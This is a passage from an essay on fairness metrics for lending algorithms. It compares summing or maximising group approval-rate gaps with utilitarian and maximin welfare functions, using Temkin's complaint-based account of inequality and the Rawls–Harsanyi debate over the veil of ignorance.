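| Utilitarian welfare | D, A and B tied, C |
| Maximin welfare | D, B, A, C |

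The gap measures and the welfare functions rank C and D in opposite order, one first and the other last. The lender's choice between the sum and the maximum affects only the order of A and B. A lender who followed either gap measure would choose the policy that gives every group its lowest rate.

Neither measure has a term for the level of welfare. Adding 0.10 to every group's rate raises the mean and the lowest rate by 0.10 but leaves every gap unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022) distinguishes such absolute measures from relative ones, which stay the same when all the values are multiplied by the same number. Dividing an absolute measure by the mean makes it relative. The total gap becomes a multiple of the Gini coefficient, and the largest gap becomes what Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness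 in an Optimization Model*, call the relative range. But a relative measure is also zero whenever all the rates are equal, however low they are.

No choice of welfare function could remove the conflict for all policies. Every gap is zero if all four groups have a rate of 0.20, and also if they all have a rate of 0.90. A function that ranked policies exactly as the total gap or the largest gap does would have to score these two outcomes equally. Even the weakest version of the Pareto principle requires the outcome with 0.90 to rank higher, since everyone gains. A gap measure with a minus sign in front therefore does not respond to how well off people are, even if it is called a welfare function.

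This may not matter in some situations. Chen and Hooker accept pure fairness functions where equity is the only concern. Stark and Budzinski suggest that policymakers could rely on the Gini coefficient alone if everyone lived comfortably. Most lending decisions are different, because applicants also care whether they get the loan.

### Subtracting a penalty from the mean

The usual repair is to put the level back in:

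W = mean − λ × (inequality measure)

The multiplier λ ≥ 0 sets how much weight the spread gets relative to the average. Sen's function uses the total gap as the spread, with λ = 1/k². For four groups, lowering the total gap by 0.16 therefore raises welfare as much as raising the average rate by 0.01, which is four more loans for every 400 applicants. *Evaluating the Impact of Regulatory Policies on Social Welfare in Difference-in-Difference Settings* (2023) uses the Gini welfare function to split a policy's impact into an effect on the mean and an effect on inequality. In the lending example, replacing B with D raises the mean by 0.175 and the inequality penalty by about 0.016, for a net gain of 0.159. Replacing A with B leaves the mean unchanged and raises the penalty by 0.015, so welfare falls by 0.015.

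As λ increases, the ranking gradually becomes that of the gap measure alone. With the total gap as the penalty, the order is D, A, B, C for any small positive λ. C overtakes B at λ = 0.21, A at 0.25 and D at 0.28. D then falls behind A at 0.35 and B at 0.67, which gives the order C, A, B, D, the same as for the total gap alone.

The function stops respecting the Pareto principle well before that. Suppose only the best-off group's rate rises, by a small amount x. The mean goes up by x/k, and the total gap goes up by (k − 1)x because the best-off group moves away from each of the others. The score therefore falls if λ is above 1/(k(k − 1)), which is 1/12 for four groups. Raising any other group's rate increases the total gap by less or reduces it, so no smaller λ violates the principle.

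With λ = 0.10, policy A scores 0.50 − 0.12 = 0.38. If group 4's rate rises from 0.70 to 0.80 and the others stay the same, the mean rises to 0.525 and the total gap to 1.50, so the score falls to 0.375. A lender using this function would therefore turn down additional loans to group 4 even if the other groups' rates didn't change. Sen's multiplier of 1/16 is below the limit, and Stark and Budzinski prove in general that a gain for any one person raises Sen's welfare. They call the result surprising because a gain at the top raises the Gini coefficient.

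The same calculation gives a limit of 1/k for the largest gap, because when the best-off group gains x, the largest gap rises by x and the mean rises by x/k. Below either limit, the function satisfies the Pareto principle in full. At the limit, a gain for the best-off group alone doesn't change the score, so only the weaker version of the principle holds.

Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, use welfare functions to divide opportunities fairly among participants such as taxi drivers. They require that a welfare function never fall when nobody becomes worse off, which they call monotonicity. The Gini coefficient on its own violates monotonicity, and they list Sen's function as the corrected version. They also state that the mean minus any convex, symmetric penalty that is zero under perfect equality meets their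 conditions, but they give no limit on the penalty's multiplier. The total gap is such a penalty, and the example with λ = 0.10 shows that the multiplier needs a limit.

Researchers use the same construction for losses, where lower is better and the penalty is added to the mean. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) includes the mean–upper semideviation, which in its basic form is the average loss plus a multiple of the average amount by which losses exceed that average. This multiplier is also limited, to at most 1, because above 1 lowering someone's loss could make the score worse.

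Writing each repaired function as a set of weights on the ranked groups makes it easier to compare with the utilitarian and maximin functions. All the repaired functions belong to the generalised Gini family, whose weights never increase from the worst-off group to the best-off. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) describes the family as running from utilitarian welfare, with equal weights, to egalitarian welfare, with all the weight on the worst-off. The weights for four groups are as follows.

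| Welfare function | Worst-off | Second | Third | Best-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean − T/16 (Sen) | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Mean − T/12 (limit for the total gap) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Mean − L/4 (limit for the largest gap) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Maximin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the largest gap and λ = 1/4, the scores are 0.40 for A, 0.41 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.55 for D. The order is D, B, A, C, as under maximin. But the function is still far from maximin. At the largest λ that avoids negative weights, each penalty gives the worst-off group a weight of 2/k, which is half for four groups and a sixth for twelve. A larger λ puts more weight on the worst-off group, but it makes the best-off group's weight negative, so the score rises when that group loses loans. With more than two groups, no λ turns the mean minus λ times the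 largest gap into maximin.

### What the labels describe

*Welfare-Centric Clustering* (2025) uses "utilitarian" and "Rawlsian" in their standard senses. The problem is to sort data points into clusters in a way that is fair to several groups. Each group has a disutility, which measures how badly the clustering serves it. The utilitarian objective minimises the sum of the disutilities, and the Rawlsian objective minimises the largest one.

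The lending example can be set up the same way if a group's disutility is the share of its applicants who are refused. For A the refusal rates are 0.70, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.30. The sums are 2.00 for A, 2.00 for B, 3.20 for C and 1.30 for D, and the maximums are 0.70, 0.68, 0.80 and 0.60. The sum reproduces the utilitarian ranking, including the tie between A and B, and the maximum reproduces the maximin ranking. Duong and Conrad apply the same two operations to the differences between groups. "Utilitarian" and "Rawlsian" are then apt descriptions of how the measures aggregate gaps, either by summing them or by taking only the largest, but not of how they aggregate welfare.

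## The case for adding up all the gaps

The total gap has a philosophical basis in the work of Larry Temkin, although minimising it is not the same as maximising utilitarian welfare. Temkin's account of inequality, set out in a 1986 article and expanded in his book *Inequality* (1993), starts from the idea that it is bad, because unfair, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. To judge how bad the inequality in a population is, one works out the size of each person's complaint and combines the complaints into a single number.

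### Complaints and reference points

A complaint is how far someone falls short of a reference point. Cowell and Ebert (2004), in *Complaints and inequality*, point out that it exists regardless of how the disadvantaged person feels about it. This distinguishes it from envy and from Sen's reading of the Gini coefficient, which relied on people's distress at having less. Complaints therefore suit lending better than measures based on feelings, since applicants seldom know how often a bank approves people from other groups.

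Temkin concentrates on three reference points for a person's complaint: the average, the best-off person, and everyone who is better off. With the average, only those below it have a complaint. With everyone who is better off, a person's complaint is the sum of the distances to all of them. One can then add up the complaints, add them up with extra weight on the larger ones, or look only at the complaint of the worst-off. The table applies all nine combinations to policies A and B, using squares as the example of extra weight.

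| Reference point | Way of combining | A | B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Sum | 0.20 | 0.36 | A |
| Average | Sum of squares | 0.04 | 0.06 | A |
| Average | Worst-off only | 0.20 | 0.18 | B |
| Best-off | Sum | 0.80 | 0.72 | B |
| Best-off | Sum of squares | 0.24 | 0.26 | A |
| Best-off | Worst-off only | 0.40 | 0.36 | B |
| All better off | Sum | 1.20 | 1.44 | A |
| All better off | Sum of squares | 0.72 | 1.04 | A |
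| All better off | Worst-off only | 0.80 | 0.72 | B |

The total gap is the plain sum of complaints against all better-off groups. Under policy A, group 1 is 0.20 behind two groups and 0.40 behind another, so its complaint is 0.80. Groups 2 and 3 each have a complaint of 0.20 against group 4, which has none. The complaints add up to 1.20, the same as the total gap. The two numbers always match, because in any pair with unequal rates exactly one group is behind, so each gap is part of exactly one complaint. (The largest gap is in the table too, as the worst-off group's complaint against the best-off.)

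In *The Levelling-Down Objection and the additive measure of the badness of inequality*, Gustafsson (2020) attributes this sum, applied to individuals, to Temkin. But Temkin does not think it captures everything about inequality. In *Inequality*, an essay summarising his book, Temkin (2001) counts at least twelve aspects of the idea and accepts that they often conflict.

Temkin's account also applies only to undeserved differences. A raw total gap includes every difference in rates, whatever its cause, so it equals the sum of complaints only if none of the difference is deserved. A lender who thinks some of the difference is deserved could instead compare true positive rates, which cover only creditworthy applicants.

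### Why count every gap?

The main argument for adding is that the number of gaps matters. If it is bad for one person to be worse off than another, it is worse for two people to be, and it is worse to be behind two people than behind one. In the book, Temkin compares this to the basic utilitarian insight that "more of the bad is worse than less of the bad". The 2001 essay extends the point to other ideals: more pain is worse than less, and more infringements of liberty are worse than fewer. Temkin argues that someone who lets numbers count for utility may have to let them count for equality too, or risk inconsistent overall judgments.

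The largest gap does not reflect numbers in this way. Suppose a lender changes policy A by lowering group 2's rate from 0.50 to 0.30 and raising group 3's from 0.50 to 0.70. With 100 applicants in each group, 20 people in group 2 lose loans and 20 in group 3 gain them. The largest gap stays at 0.40, but the total rises from 1.20 to 1.60 because two groups are now at the bottom, each 0.40 behind two others.

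However, the total does not reflect every change in the middle groups. If groups 2 and 3 both move from 0.50 to 0.60, it stays at 1.20, because their gaps to group 4 shrink by as much as their gaps to group 1 grow. With four groups, changing the distance between the middle two changes the total, but shifting both by the same amount does not.

Temkin tests intuitions about numbers with a sequence of populations that have the same two levels of welfare but different numbers of people at each. Arrhenius (2013), in *Egalitarian Concerns and Population Change*, works through a version with 1,000 people. There are 999 unequal pairs when one person is worse off than everyone else, 250,000 when the population is split evenly, and 999 again when one person is better off than everyone else. Similarly, if four groups have rates of either 0.30 or 0.70, the total gap is 1.20 with one group at the lower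 rate, 1.60 with two, and 1.20 with three, while the largest gap is 0.40 in all three cases.

Temkin notes other views of the sequence. Inequality can seem most offensive when a few people bear all of it, like the victims of a bully, or when almost everyone is behind, as in the common picture of medieval Europe, with a few nobles in luxury and a mass of struggling peasants. Temkin suspects that the first intuition helps explain why people took so long to recognise discrimination against women, who were half the population and so did not look singled out. The total gap gives the most weight to an even split like this.

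Adding also makes it possible to trade improvements off against each other. If the group in position m, counting from the lowest rate, gains a small amount x, it moves away from the m − 1 groups below it and towards the k − m groups above it. The total changes by

(2m − k − 1)x

For four groups, the multipliers are −3, −1, +1 and +3. Under policy D, raising group 1's rate by 0.03 or group 2's by 0.09 therefore lowers the total from 1.70 to 1.61. The first change also lowers the largest gap from 0.50 to 0.47, but the second leaves it unchanged, so a lender who used the largest gap would see no reason to help group 2.

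For the same reason, the total gap always falls when part of one group's rate moves to a group of the same size with a lower rate, as long as their order doesn't change. For example, moving 0.02 from group 3 to group 2 under policy D lowers the total to 1.66. The total gap therefore satisfies the strict version of the transfer principle, applied to disparity. The largest gap satisfies only the weak version, since transfers between middle groups leave it unchanged.

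Cowell and Ebert examine complaints through axioms, mainly with the best-off person as the reference point. They require the overall complaint to double when all incomes double, and to stay the same when everyone receives the same extra amount. It must also fall when anyone below the top gains. Together with three more technical conditions, these requirements lead to a single family of measures:

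inequality = [Σ wₘ(xₖ − xₘ)^ε]^(1/ε), summed over m = 1, …, k−1

Here xₖ is the highest income, the weights wₘ are positive and add up to 1, and a higher ε gives larger complaints more importance. As ε grows without limit, the measure approaches the largest gap.

The total gap breaks the rule about gains below the top, and no choice of weights produces it. If group 3's rate under policy D rises from 0.80 to 0.85, group 3 gets closer to the top group but further from groups 1 and 2, and the total rises from 1.70 to 1.75. Someone who thinks only distance from the top matters will find this perverse, but it makes sense if groups 1 and 2 can also complain about falling further behind group 3.

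Cowell and Ebert also describe a version of their family in which a complaint is the distance to the average of everyone better off. For four groups, this version equals the average gap when ε = 1 and the weights are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, starting from the worst-off. For policy A, the three terms are 0.133, 0.033 and 0.033, which add up to 0.20.

### The utilitarian's reason to reduce gaps

Utilitarians prefer smaller gaps for a different reason, diminishing marginal utility. As with income, each additional loan to a group may do less good than the one before.

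Suppose that in every group, the applicant who needs a loan most would gain 1 unit of utility from it, the one who needs it least would gain almost nothing, and the others are evenly spaced in between. The lender approves applicants with the greatest need first. Under policy A, the last loan to group 4 is worth about 0.30, while the next loan to group 1 would be worth about 0.70. Moving one loan from group 4 to group 1 therefore raises total utility by about 0.40, which equals the gap between the two groups' approval rates. With 100 applicants in each group, total utility is about 146 under A, 143.5 under B, and 150 if every group has an approval rate of 0.50.

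For a utilitarian, though, a gap matters only as a sign that some loans would do more good elsewhere. If every loan to group 4 were worth three times as much, the last loan to that group under policy A would be worth 0.90. Moving loans from group 1 to group 4 could then raise total utility, but it would widen the gap. Temkin observes that utilitarians favour transfers to the worse-off on "all and only those occasions that maximize utility", and does not regard this as support for equality in itself.

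Even when all groups have equal needs, total utility and the total gap can rank policies differently. Policy D has the highest utility of the four policies, about 171.5, but also the largest total gap. The same can happen when the number of loans is fixed. Rates of 0.26, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.58 give a total gap of 0.96 and a utility of about 146.2. Rates of 0.375, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.625 give a larger total gap, 1.00, but also a higher utility, about 146.9. Diminishing marginal utility is a reason to object to unequal rates, but it does not show that the sum of the gaps is the right way to measure the inequality.

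### Many small gaps against one severe gap

Adding up the gaps allows many small disadvantages to outweigh a severe one. In the earlier example with twelve groups, the "outlier" policy (one group at 0.30, one at 0.70 and ten at 0.50) had a smaller total gap than the "even split" (six groups at 0.50 and six at 0.63), even though its largest gap was much bigger (0.40 versus 0.13).

Temkin raised an extreme form of this problem against the additive measure and called it the *Repellant Conclusion*. No matter how large a population is or how extreme its inequalities are, the measure would rank some much larger population with tiny inequalities as worse.

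Rawls similarly criticized utilitarianism for ignoring the separateness of persons by weighing one person's losses against other people's gains as if they belonged to a single life. The criticism also applies to a sum of complaints, because nobody experiences the sum. Under the even split, each of the six lower groups has a complaint of 6 × 0.13 = 0.78. Under the outlier policy, the lowest group's complaint is 0.40 + 10 × 0.20 = 2.40, about three times as large.

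One reply is that the problem has limits when the number of groups is fixed. With four groups, the earlier bounds mean that the policy with the smaller sum can have a largest gap at most a third bigger than the other policy's. With twelve groups, it can be up to about 3.3 times as big. The limit for four groups is easy to accept, but the limit for twelve is much harder to accept.

It is also hard to reject all trade-offs between size and number. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Temkin's later book *Rethinking the Good* gives the example of two groups of cancer patients. One group has a slightly more serious form of the disease, so each of its members would benefit slightly more from remission, but the other group is much larger. It seems better for the larger group to recover. Policies A and B are similar, since A has one gap of 0.40 and B has four gaps of 0.36, each nearly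 as bad.

The most promising reply is to give larger complaints extra weight. If we square each group's complaint before adding, the even split scores 3.65 and the outlier policy 6.16, so the even split is now better. Squaring the individual gaps also favors the even split, with scores of 0.61 and 0.96. *The size of inequality and its badness* (Rabinowicz, 2003) gives a reason for this by distinguishing the size of an inequality between two people from its badness, which may grow faster than its size.

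Giving larger gaps more weight changes the verdict on severe cases without turning the sum into a maximum. Policy A still beats B when the gaps are squared, and B overtakes it only once the exponent passes a threshold between 13 and 14. But the exchange rate between groups now depends on how large the gaps already are, and someone has to decide how quickly the weight should increase.

### How the groups are drawn

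The total gap also depends on how many categories an analyst uses. Suppose a lender splits group 2 of policy A into two subgroups, both with a rate of 0.50. No applicant gains or loses a loan, but the number of pairs rises from six to ten and the total gap from 1.20 to 1.60. The average gap falls from 0.20 to 0.16 because the split adds pairs with no gap. The largest gap stays at 0.40.

Arrhenius finds the same pattern when a whole population doubles. If three people have welfare of 10, 20 and 20, the differences between pairs total 20 and average about 6.7. With two people at 10 and four at 20, the total is 80 and the average about 5.3. Most economists think that doubling a population leaves inequality unchanged. Arrhenius and Temkin disagree, because more people are worse off than others. That defence does not work for the lender, because its split adds no people or disadvantage.

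Arrhenius would also count equality between two people as a positive good, so many equal pairs could outweigh a few unequal ones. This avoids the Repellant Conclusion but does not solve the problem of categories. Splitting group 2 raises the number of equal pairs from one to three and unequal pairs from five to seven, so the score would still usually depend on the split.

Another problem is that the total grows quickly as people or groups are added. Gustafsson imagines a population of n people in which one person is slightly better off than everyone else. The total is n − 1 times that small advantage. Removing the advantage helps nobody, and to keep its removal from counting as an overall improvement, the weight on inequality has to shrink towards zero as n grows. The limit on the multiplier λ for group rates also shrinks, from 1/12 for four groups to 1/132 for twelve. If one subtracts a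 multiple of the average gap instead, the limit is 1/2 for any number of groups.

Multiplying each gap by both groups' population shares, as in the earlier weighted total, removes the dependence on categories:

weighted total = Σ pᵢpⱼ|rᵢ − rⱼ|, summed over all pairs i < j

With four equal groups, policy A scores 1.20/16 = 0.075. After the split, the two halves of group 2 each have a share of 1/8 instead of 1/4, so together they contribute what group 2 did before, and the score remains 0.075. If the halves have different rates, say 0.40 and 0.60, the score rises to 0.084, which is reasonable because the split has revealed a real difference.

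Weighting by size also fits Temkin's view that moral concern should be for individuals, not groups. He would favour a transfer from better-off white people to worse-off black people, but would generally oppose one from worse-off white people to better-off black people, even if black people were worse off on average.

If complaints in the lending example are about the loans themselves, each of the 200 people refused has a complaint against each of the 200 approved, so policies A and B both produce 40,000 complaints of equal size. To distinguish the policies, we have to treat each group's approval rate as its members' chance of a loan. Each gap between two groups then counts once for each of the 100 × 100 pairs of applicants, and the complaints sum to 12,000 under A and 14,400 under B. These sums are the weighted totals multiplied by 400². Temkin thinks egalitarians should care about opportunity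 as well as welfare, so complaints about chances fit his account.

A serious disadvantage of the weighted total is that it gives little weight to the treatment of small minorities. Suppose a lender refuses everyone from a group that makes up 1% of applicants and approves half of everyone else. The weighted total is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.00495. For a lender with two equal-sized groups and approval rates of 0.49 and 0.51, it is 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.005. By this measure, refusing every minority applicant is slightly less bad than a difference of two percentage points between two halves of the applicants.

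Weighting larger complaints more also helps here, if complaints are calculated person by person. Let an applicant's complaint be the sum of the distances to all better-off groups, each multiplied by that group's population share. Each member of the excluded minority then has a complaint of 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.495, while each member of the lower half in the other case has one of 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01. Squaring these and multiplying by the share of people who have them gives 0.00245 for the exclusion and 0.00005 for the small difference, so the exclusion is now about 49 times as bad. Splitting a group into parts with equal rates still makes no difference. But the result is no longer the total gap as Duong and Conrad define it.

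### Which complaints people recognise

Researchers have used questionnaires to find out whether ordinary judgments of inequality follow principles like these. Jancewicz's *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined* describes an influential survey in which Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell questioned 1,108 students in the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany. It also reports a replication with 131 students in Warsaw. One question asked whether incomes of 5, 8 and 10 became more or less unequal when all three doubled, and another asked the same about adding 5 to each.

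Doubling every income doubles the total gap, and adding 5 to each leaves it unchanged. Only 17% of the original students and 26% of the Polish students gave answers consistent with both results. By comparison, 37% of the original students and 16% of the Polish students gave the answers that match a relative measure such as the Gini coefficient, where doubling changes nothing and adding 5 reduces inequality.

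But the answers are not very reliable. Of the Polish students, 24% answered that neither change affected inequality, which is hard to reconcile with any standard measure. In follow-up interviews, some said they had marked "the same" when in doubt. When Jancewicz asked interviewees to rank all three distributions together, most put them at different levels.

Devooght (2003) tested Temkin's principles in *Measuring Inequality by Counting 'Complaints'*. The study used Amiel and Cowell's method, with numerical and verbal questions, to see which of nine aspects of inequality appealed to students. A "considerable majority" gave answers consistent with adding up complaints measured against the average and giving larger ones extra weight. According to the 2002 working paper of the same title, the responses also supported the result of a poll Temkin had reported.

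Devooght's students tended to add complaints, as the total gap does, but they used a different reference point and gave some complaints more weight than others. If complaints are weighted by squaring them, the combination the students favoured scores policy A at 0.04 and policy B at 0.06, so A is better by this measure as well as by the total gap.

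## The case for minimising the largest gap

The largest gap measures only one of the complaints in Temkin's framework, that of the worst-off group against the best-off. Under policy A, someone in group 1 would have had a 0.40 higher chance of a loan as a member of group 4. For groups 2 and 3 the difference is 0.20, and for group 4 it is zero. Minimising the largest gap therefore minimises the greatest disadvantage anyone has because of their group.

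Improvements for other groups cannot offset this loss. If a lender switches from policy B to policy A, group 1's rate falls from 0.32 to 0.30, and the largest gap grows. The total gap still shrinks because group 2 moves up and group 3 moves down, but members of group 1 could object that group 2's gain does not help them.

### A limit that holds for every pair

An auditor can also use the largest gap to check whether any two groups differ by more than a set limit, such as 0.05.

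A limit on the total or the average gives a much weaker guarantee. The total gap is at least k − 1 times the largest gap, so the largest gap can be up to k/2 times the average. With twelve groups, the average gap can be 0.05 while the largest is 0.30, as when eleven job types have a rate of 0.60 and the twelfth has a rate of 0.30.

The guarantee also carries over to broader groups. When two groups are merged, the merged rate is a weighted average of the original rates, so it lies between them. If no two combinations of ethnicity and sex differ by more than 0.05, then men and women don't either, and neither do any two ethnic groups. Small gaps between broad groups don't guarantee small gaps between combinations, as the earlier dataset of four people showed. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the measured rates, which are less reliable for small groups.

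### Choosing without knowing one's place

Duong and Conrad's Rawlsian label suggests a deeper justification. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people in an "original position", choosing their society's principles from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their social position, talents and particular interests. They care about their own prospects but cannot tailor the principles to suit themselves. Rawls argued that, since any of them could turn out to be worst-off, they would choose the arrangement whose worst position is better than that of any alternative. For social and economic inequalities, this reasoning leads to the difference principle.

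Rawls recommended maximin only for some uncertain choices. It suits the original position because the parties have no sound basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, could end up in a position they would find intolerable under another rule, and cannot revise their choice later.

The economist John Harsanyi published a similar thought experiment in the 1950s, before Rawls, and drew a different conclusion from it. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) explains that the chooser has the same chance, 1/n, of becoming each of the n people in a society, and maximises expected utility. That expected utility equals the average utility of everyone in the society, so this version of the veil of ignorance supports utilitarian welfare.

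*Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* (Liang and Lu, 2024) puts both versions into one formula. The chooser maximises Σ pᵢφ(uᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of becoming person i and φ is an increasing function that captures attitudes to risk. If φ is a straight line, the formula gives Harsanyi's average. If φ rises more slowly as utility increases, the chooser is averse to risk. With φ(u) = √u and two equally likely people, utilities of (2, 2) score 1.41 and utilities of (1, 3) score 1.37, so the chooser prefers the equal outcome although the totals are the same. As risk aversion grows without limit, the formula approaches Rawls's maximin.

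### Harsanyi's criticism and Rawls's reply

Harsanyi argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions because it ignores probabilities. In one example, someone in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The plane might crash, so maximin requires taking the New York job, however unlikely a crash is.

Harsanyi thought the difference principle has similar problems. Suppose a society can spend its spare resources either on teaching mathematics to an exceptionally gifted person or on training someone with a severe learning disability, who would benefit only slightly. As an illustration, say the teaching would raise the gifted person's welfare from 50 to 80, and the training would raise the disabled person's from 10 to 11. Maximin selects the training because it raises the welfare of the worst-off person, although the teaching would add 30 times as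 much welfare.

Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and was never a rule for how doctors should treat patients or universities should treat students. Harsanyi answered that the same conflict arises when a whole society divides medical or educational resources among hundreds of thousands of people. He asked how many people a decision must affect before different moral principles apply.

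That answer works if Rawls's distinction is about how many people are affected. It works less well if he is distinguishing the institutions that shape people's whole lives from the individual decisions made within them. But a national education budget does shape people's lives, so Harsanyi's larger example still has force. Rawls also limited the least advantaged to people within a normal range of abilities, which excludes the disabled person in the example but leaves open what society owes to people outside that range.

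They also disagreed about whether the parties should use probabilities at all. Rawls thought they should not assign probabilities without evidence. Harsanyi replied that they cannot avoid it, since anyone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were almost certain. *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler, 2018) traces the disagreement to different moral ideals. On this account, Rawls's set-up represents autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's equal chances represent an ideal of impersonality.

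Gustafsson argues that even the parties in Rawls's original position would not choose the difference principle. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, respond that Gustafsson begs the question in favour of utilitarianism by assuming, in the models behind this argument, that individual rationality carries over to collective choices.

### No standard rule minimises the gap

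Even if Rawls is right here, the parties would choose maximin, which is a different rule from minimising the largest gap. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four rules for choosing when probabilities are unknown. The table applies them to a person who could belong to any of the four groups and wants the best chance of a loan.

| Rule | What it compares | Choice between A and B | Best of the four policies |
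|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Average, with equal chances | Tie | D |
| Wald (maximin) | Worst outcome | B | D |
| Savage (minimax regret) | Largest loss from not having the other policy | Tie | D |
| Hurwicz | Weighted mix of best and worst outcomes | B if the worst has more weight, A if the best does | D |

All four rules select D because it gives every group its highest rate, but minimising the largest gap ranks D last. The Hurwicz score equals the lowest rate plus a multiple of the largest gap, so of two policies with the same lowest rate, the one with the larger gap scores higher.

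Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, turns the original position into a game. One player designs a world, and an opponent decides whose place in it the designer will take. If the opponent can choose freely, the designer's best strategy is maximin. Restricting the opponent's choice gives milder welfare functions. For example, if the opponent must assign the probabilities 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16 to four groups, but can decide which group gets which, the designer's expected payoff is Sen's welfare function.

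The designer would minimise the largest gap only if they cared about how far their rate fell below the highest rate, rather than about the rate itself. But Rawls assumed that the parties do not envy each other, so they would have no reason to accept a lower rate just to be closer to the top.

Liang and Lu show that the conflict also arises with equal-rate constraints. In their example, a doctor knows only which of two equal-sized groups a patient belongs to. A treatment is needed by 90% of one group and 10% of the other, and each patient benefits from a correct decision. Anyone choosing from behind the veil, however averse to risk, would treat everyone in the high-need group and nobody in the other. Both groups would get the right decision 90% of the time. Statistical parity and equalized odds both require equal treatment rates here, which reduces the average share of correct decisions to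 50%.

The gap in treatment rates under the better policy is 1, the largest possible, but the gap in correct decisions is zero. The conflict therefore depends on which rate the constraint covers. Liang and Lu prove more generally that for every veil-of-ignorance rule of this kind and every designer who maximises accuracy under one of the standard equality constraints, their choices differ in some population. They conclude that the constraints need a different justification, which may still exist.

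### What the difference principle permits

Rawls's difference principle requires inequalities to be to "the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society" (*Political Liberalism*, quoted in Freeman 2024, *A Response*). If we treat a group's rate as its benefit, the principle favours D over C, because the worst-off group's higher rate under D justifies the wider gap.

The difference principle is still partly linked to gaps. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, points out that Rawls used equal division as the benchmark for whether people benefit from an inequality, so it is not enough for everyone to gain compared with an existing unequal society.

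The benchmark matters most when the total is fixed. If a lender has 200 loans for four groups of 100 applicants each, an equal division gives every group an approval rate of 0.50, and any gap puts at least one group below that. Equal rates are then best under both the difference principle and the largest-gap measure, although the two can still rank unequal policies differently, as with B and E in the earlier comparison. If inequality can increase the total, equal rates still minimise the largest gap but may no longer be best under the difference principle.

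The choice between A and B also depends on who counts as least advantaged. According to *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), Rawls's difference principle gives priority to the total or average benefits of a wider group at the bottom, not just to the single worst-off person. If that group consists of the two lowest-rate groups in the lending example, its average rate is 0.40 under A and 0.32 under B. This reading favours A, while maximin and the largest gap both favour B.

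Rawls also identified the least advantaged by their prospects in life, including social class, natural abilities and luck. A group's approval rate for one loan may not reflect those prospects, since wealthy people may belong to a group with a low rate and poor people to one with a high rate.

### A Rawlsian defence based on errors

In *MinMax fairness*, Barsotti and Koçer (2022), who both worked at the Dutch bank ING, defend a Rawlsian approach to algorithms, using lending as their example. To illustrate the difference principle, they say that higher salaries for surgeons can be fair if they lead to better care for the sick and everyone has access to it.

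Some proponents of minimising the largest gap make four objections to parity between groups. People can dispute any choice of parity measure, and the measures require data on protected attributes that a company may lack or be legally barred from collecting. Parity can also reduce the benefit to one group without helping another, and achieving it for one attribute can create unfairness for a different one. These proponents would instead give extra weight to the cases where a model makes its largest systematic errors, and then minimise the largest error. They argue that this can help people in vulnerable groups without identifying those groups first.

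This is a better match for Rawls than minimising gaps, since it aims to improve the position of the people the model serves worst. But their formal definition is closer to parity. Under it, a model is fair if it makes no more systematic errors for any subgroup than for others. A model with error rates of 30% for two groups would satisfy this definition, while one with rates of 10% and 20% would not, although its largest error rate is lower. Their procedure would favour the second model.

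Barsotti and Koçer's claim to have found one well-justified definition also depends on the original position, from which Harsanyi reached a different result. Helping vulnerable groups without data on them works only if the large errors fall on those groups. They cite research that supports this link, but the link may not hold for every model. Their argument supports protecting the worst-served group, and several of their objections to parity apply directly to the largest gap.

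### Single decisions and the basic structure

Another difficulty is that Rawls did not design his principles for single decisions. The Prindle Institute (2026) notes that he repeatedly said they concern the basic structure of society, the main institutions that distribute rights and shape people's life prospects. The difference principle covers primary goods such as income and wealth over a lifetime. A loan can affect these, but one bank's approval rate has only a small effect on them.

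Freeman describes a debate among Rawlsians over whether this boundary excludes private law. David Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kevin Kordana apply Rawls's principles, including the difference principle, to property, contracts and torts, and Freeman and Samuel Scheffler take similar positions. On this view, the difference principle could cover credit contracts, but it would govern the legal rules for lending and would not necessarily require each bank to maximise the lowest approval rate among its applicants.

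A bank's decision also lacks most of the features that made maximin reasonable in the original position. The bank has data on approval and default rates, and it can change its policy next year. Some decisions, such as medical diagnoses or prison sentences, are more like Rawls's case because a mistake can be disastrous. But the veil of ignorance hides the probabilities that a fairness metric uses, so designers who want to compare error rates need a version of the thought experiment in which the parties know those probabilities.

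For jobs and university places, Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity takes priority over the difference principle. It requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their social background. Rawls gave equal basic liberties priority over both principles.

Fair equality of opportunity supports gap measures more than the difference principle does, because it compares people's chances. But it supports measuring gaps between people who are equally talented and motivated. Raw hiring rates also reflect differences in qualifications, and comparing only qualified applicants leaves out people who never had the chance to qualify. Rawls also allowed unequal opportunity if it improves the opportunities of those who have less, so the principle doesn't always require the smallest gap.

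### Adding up separate systems

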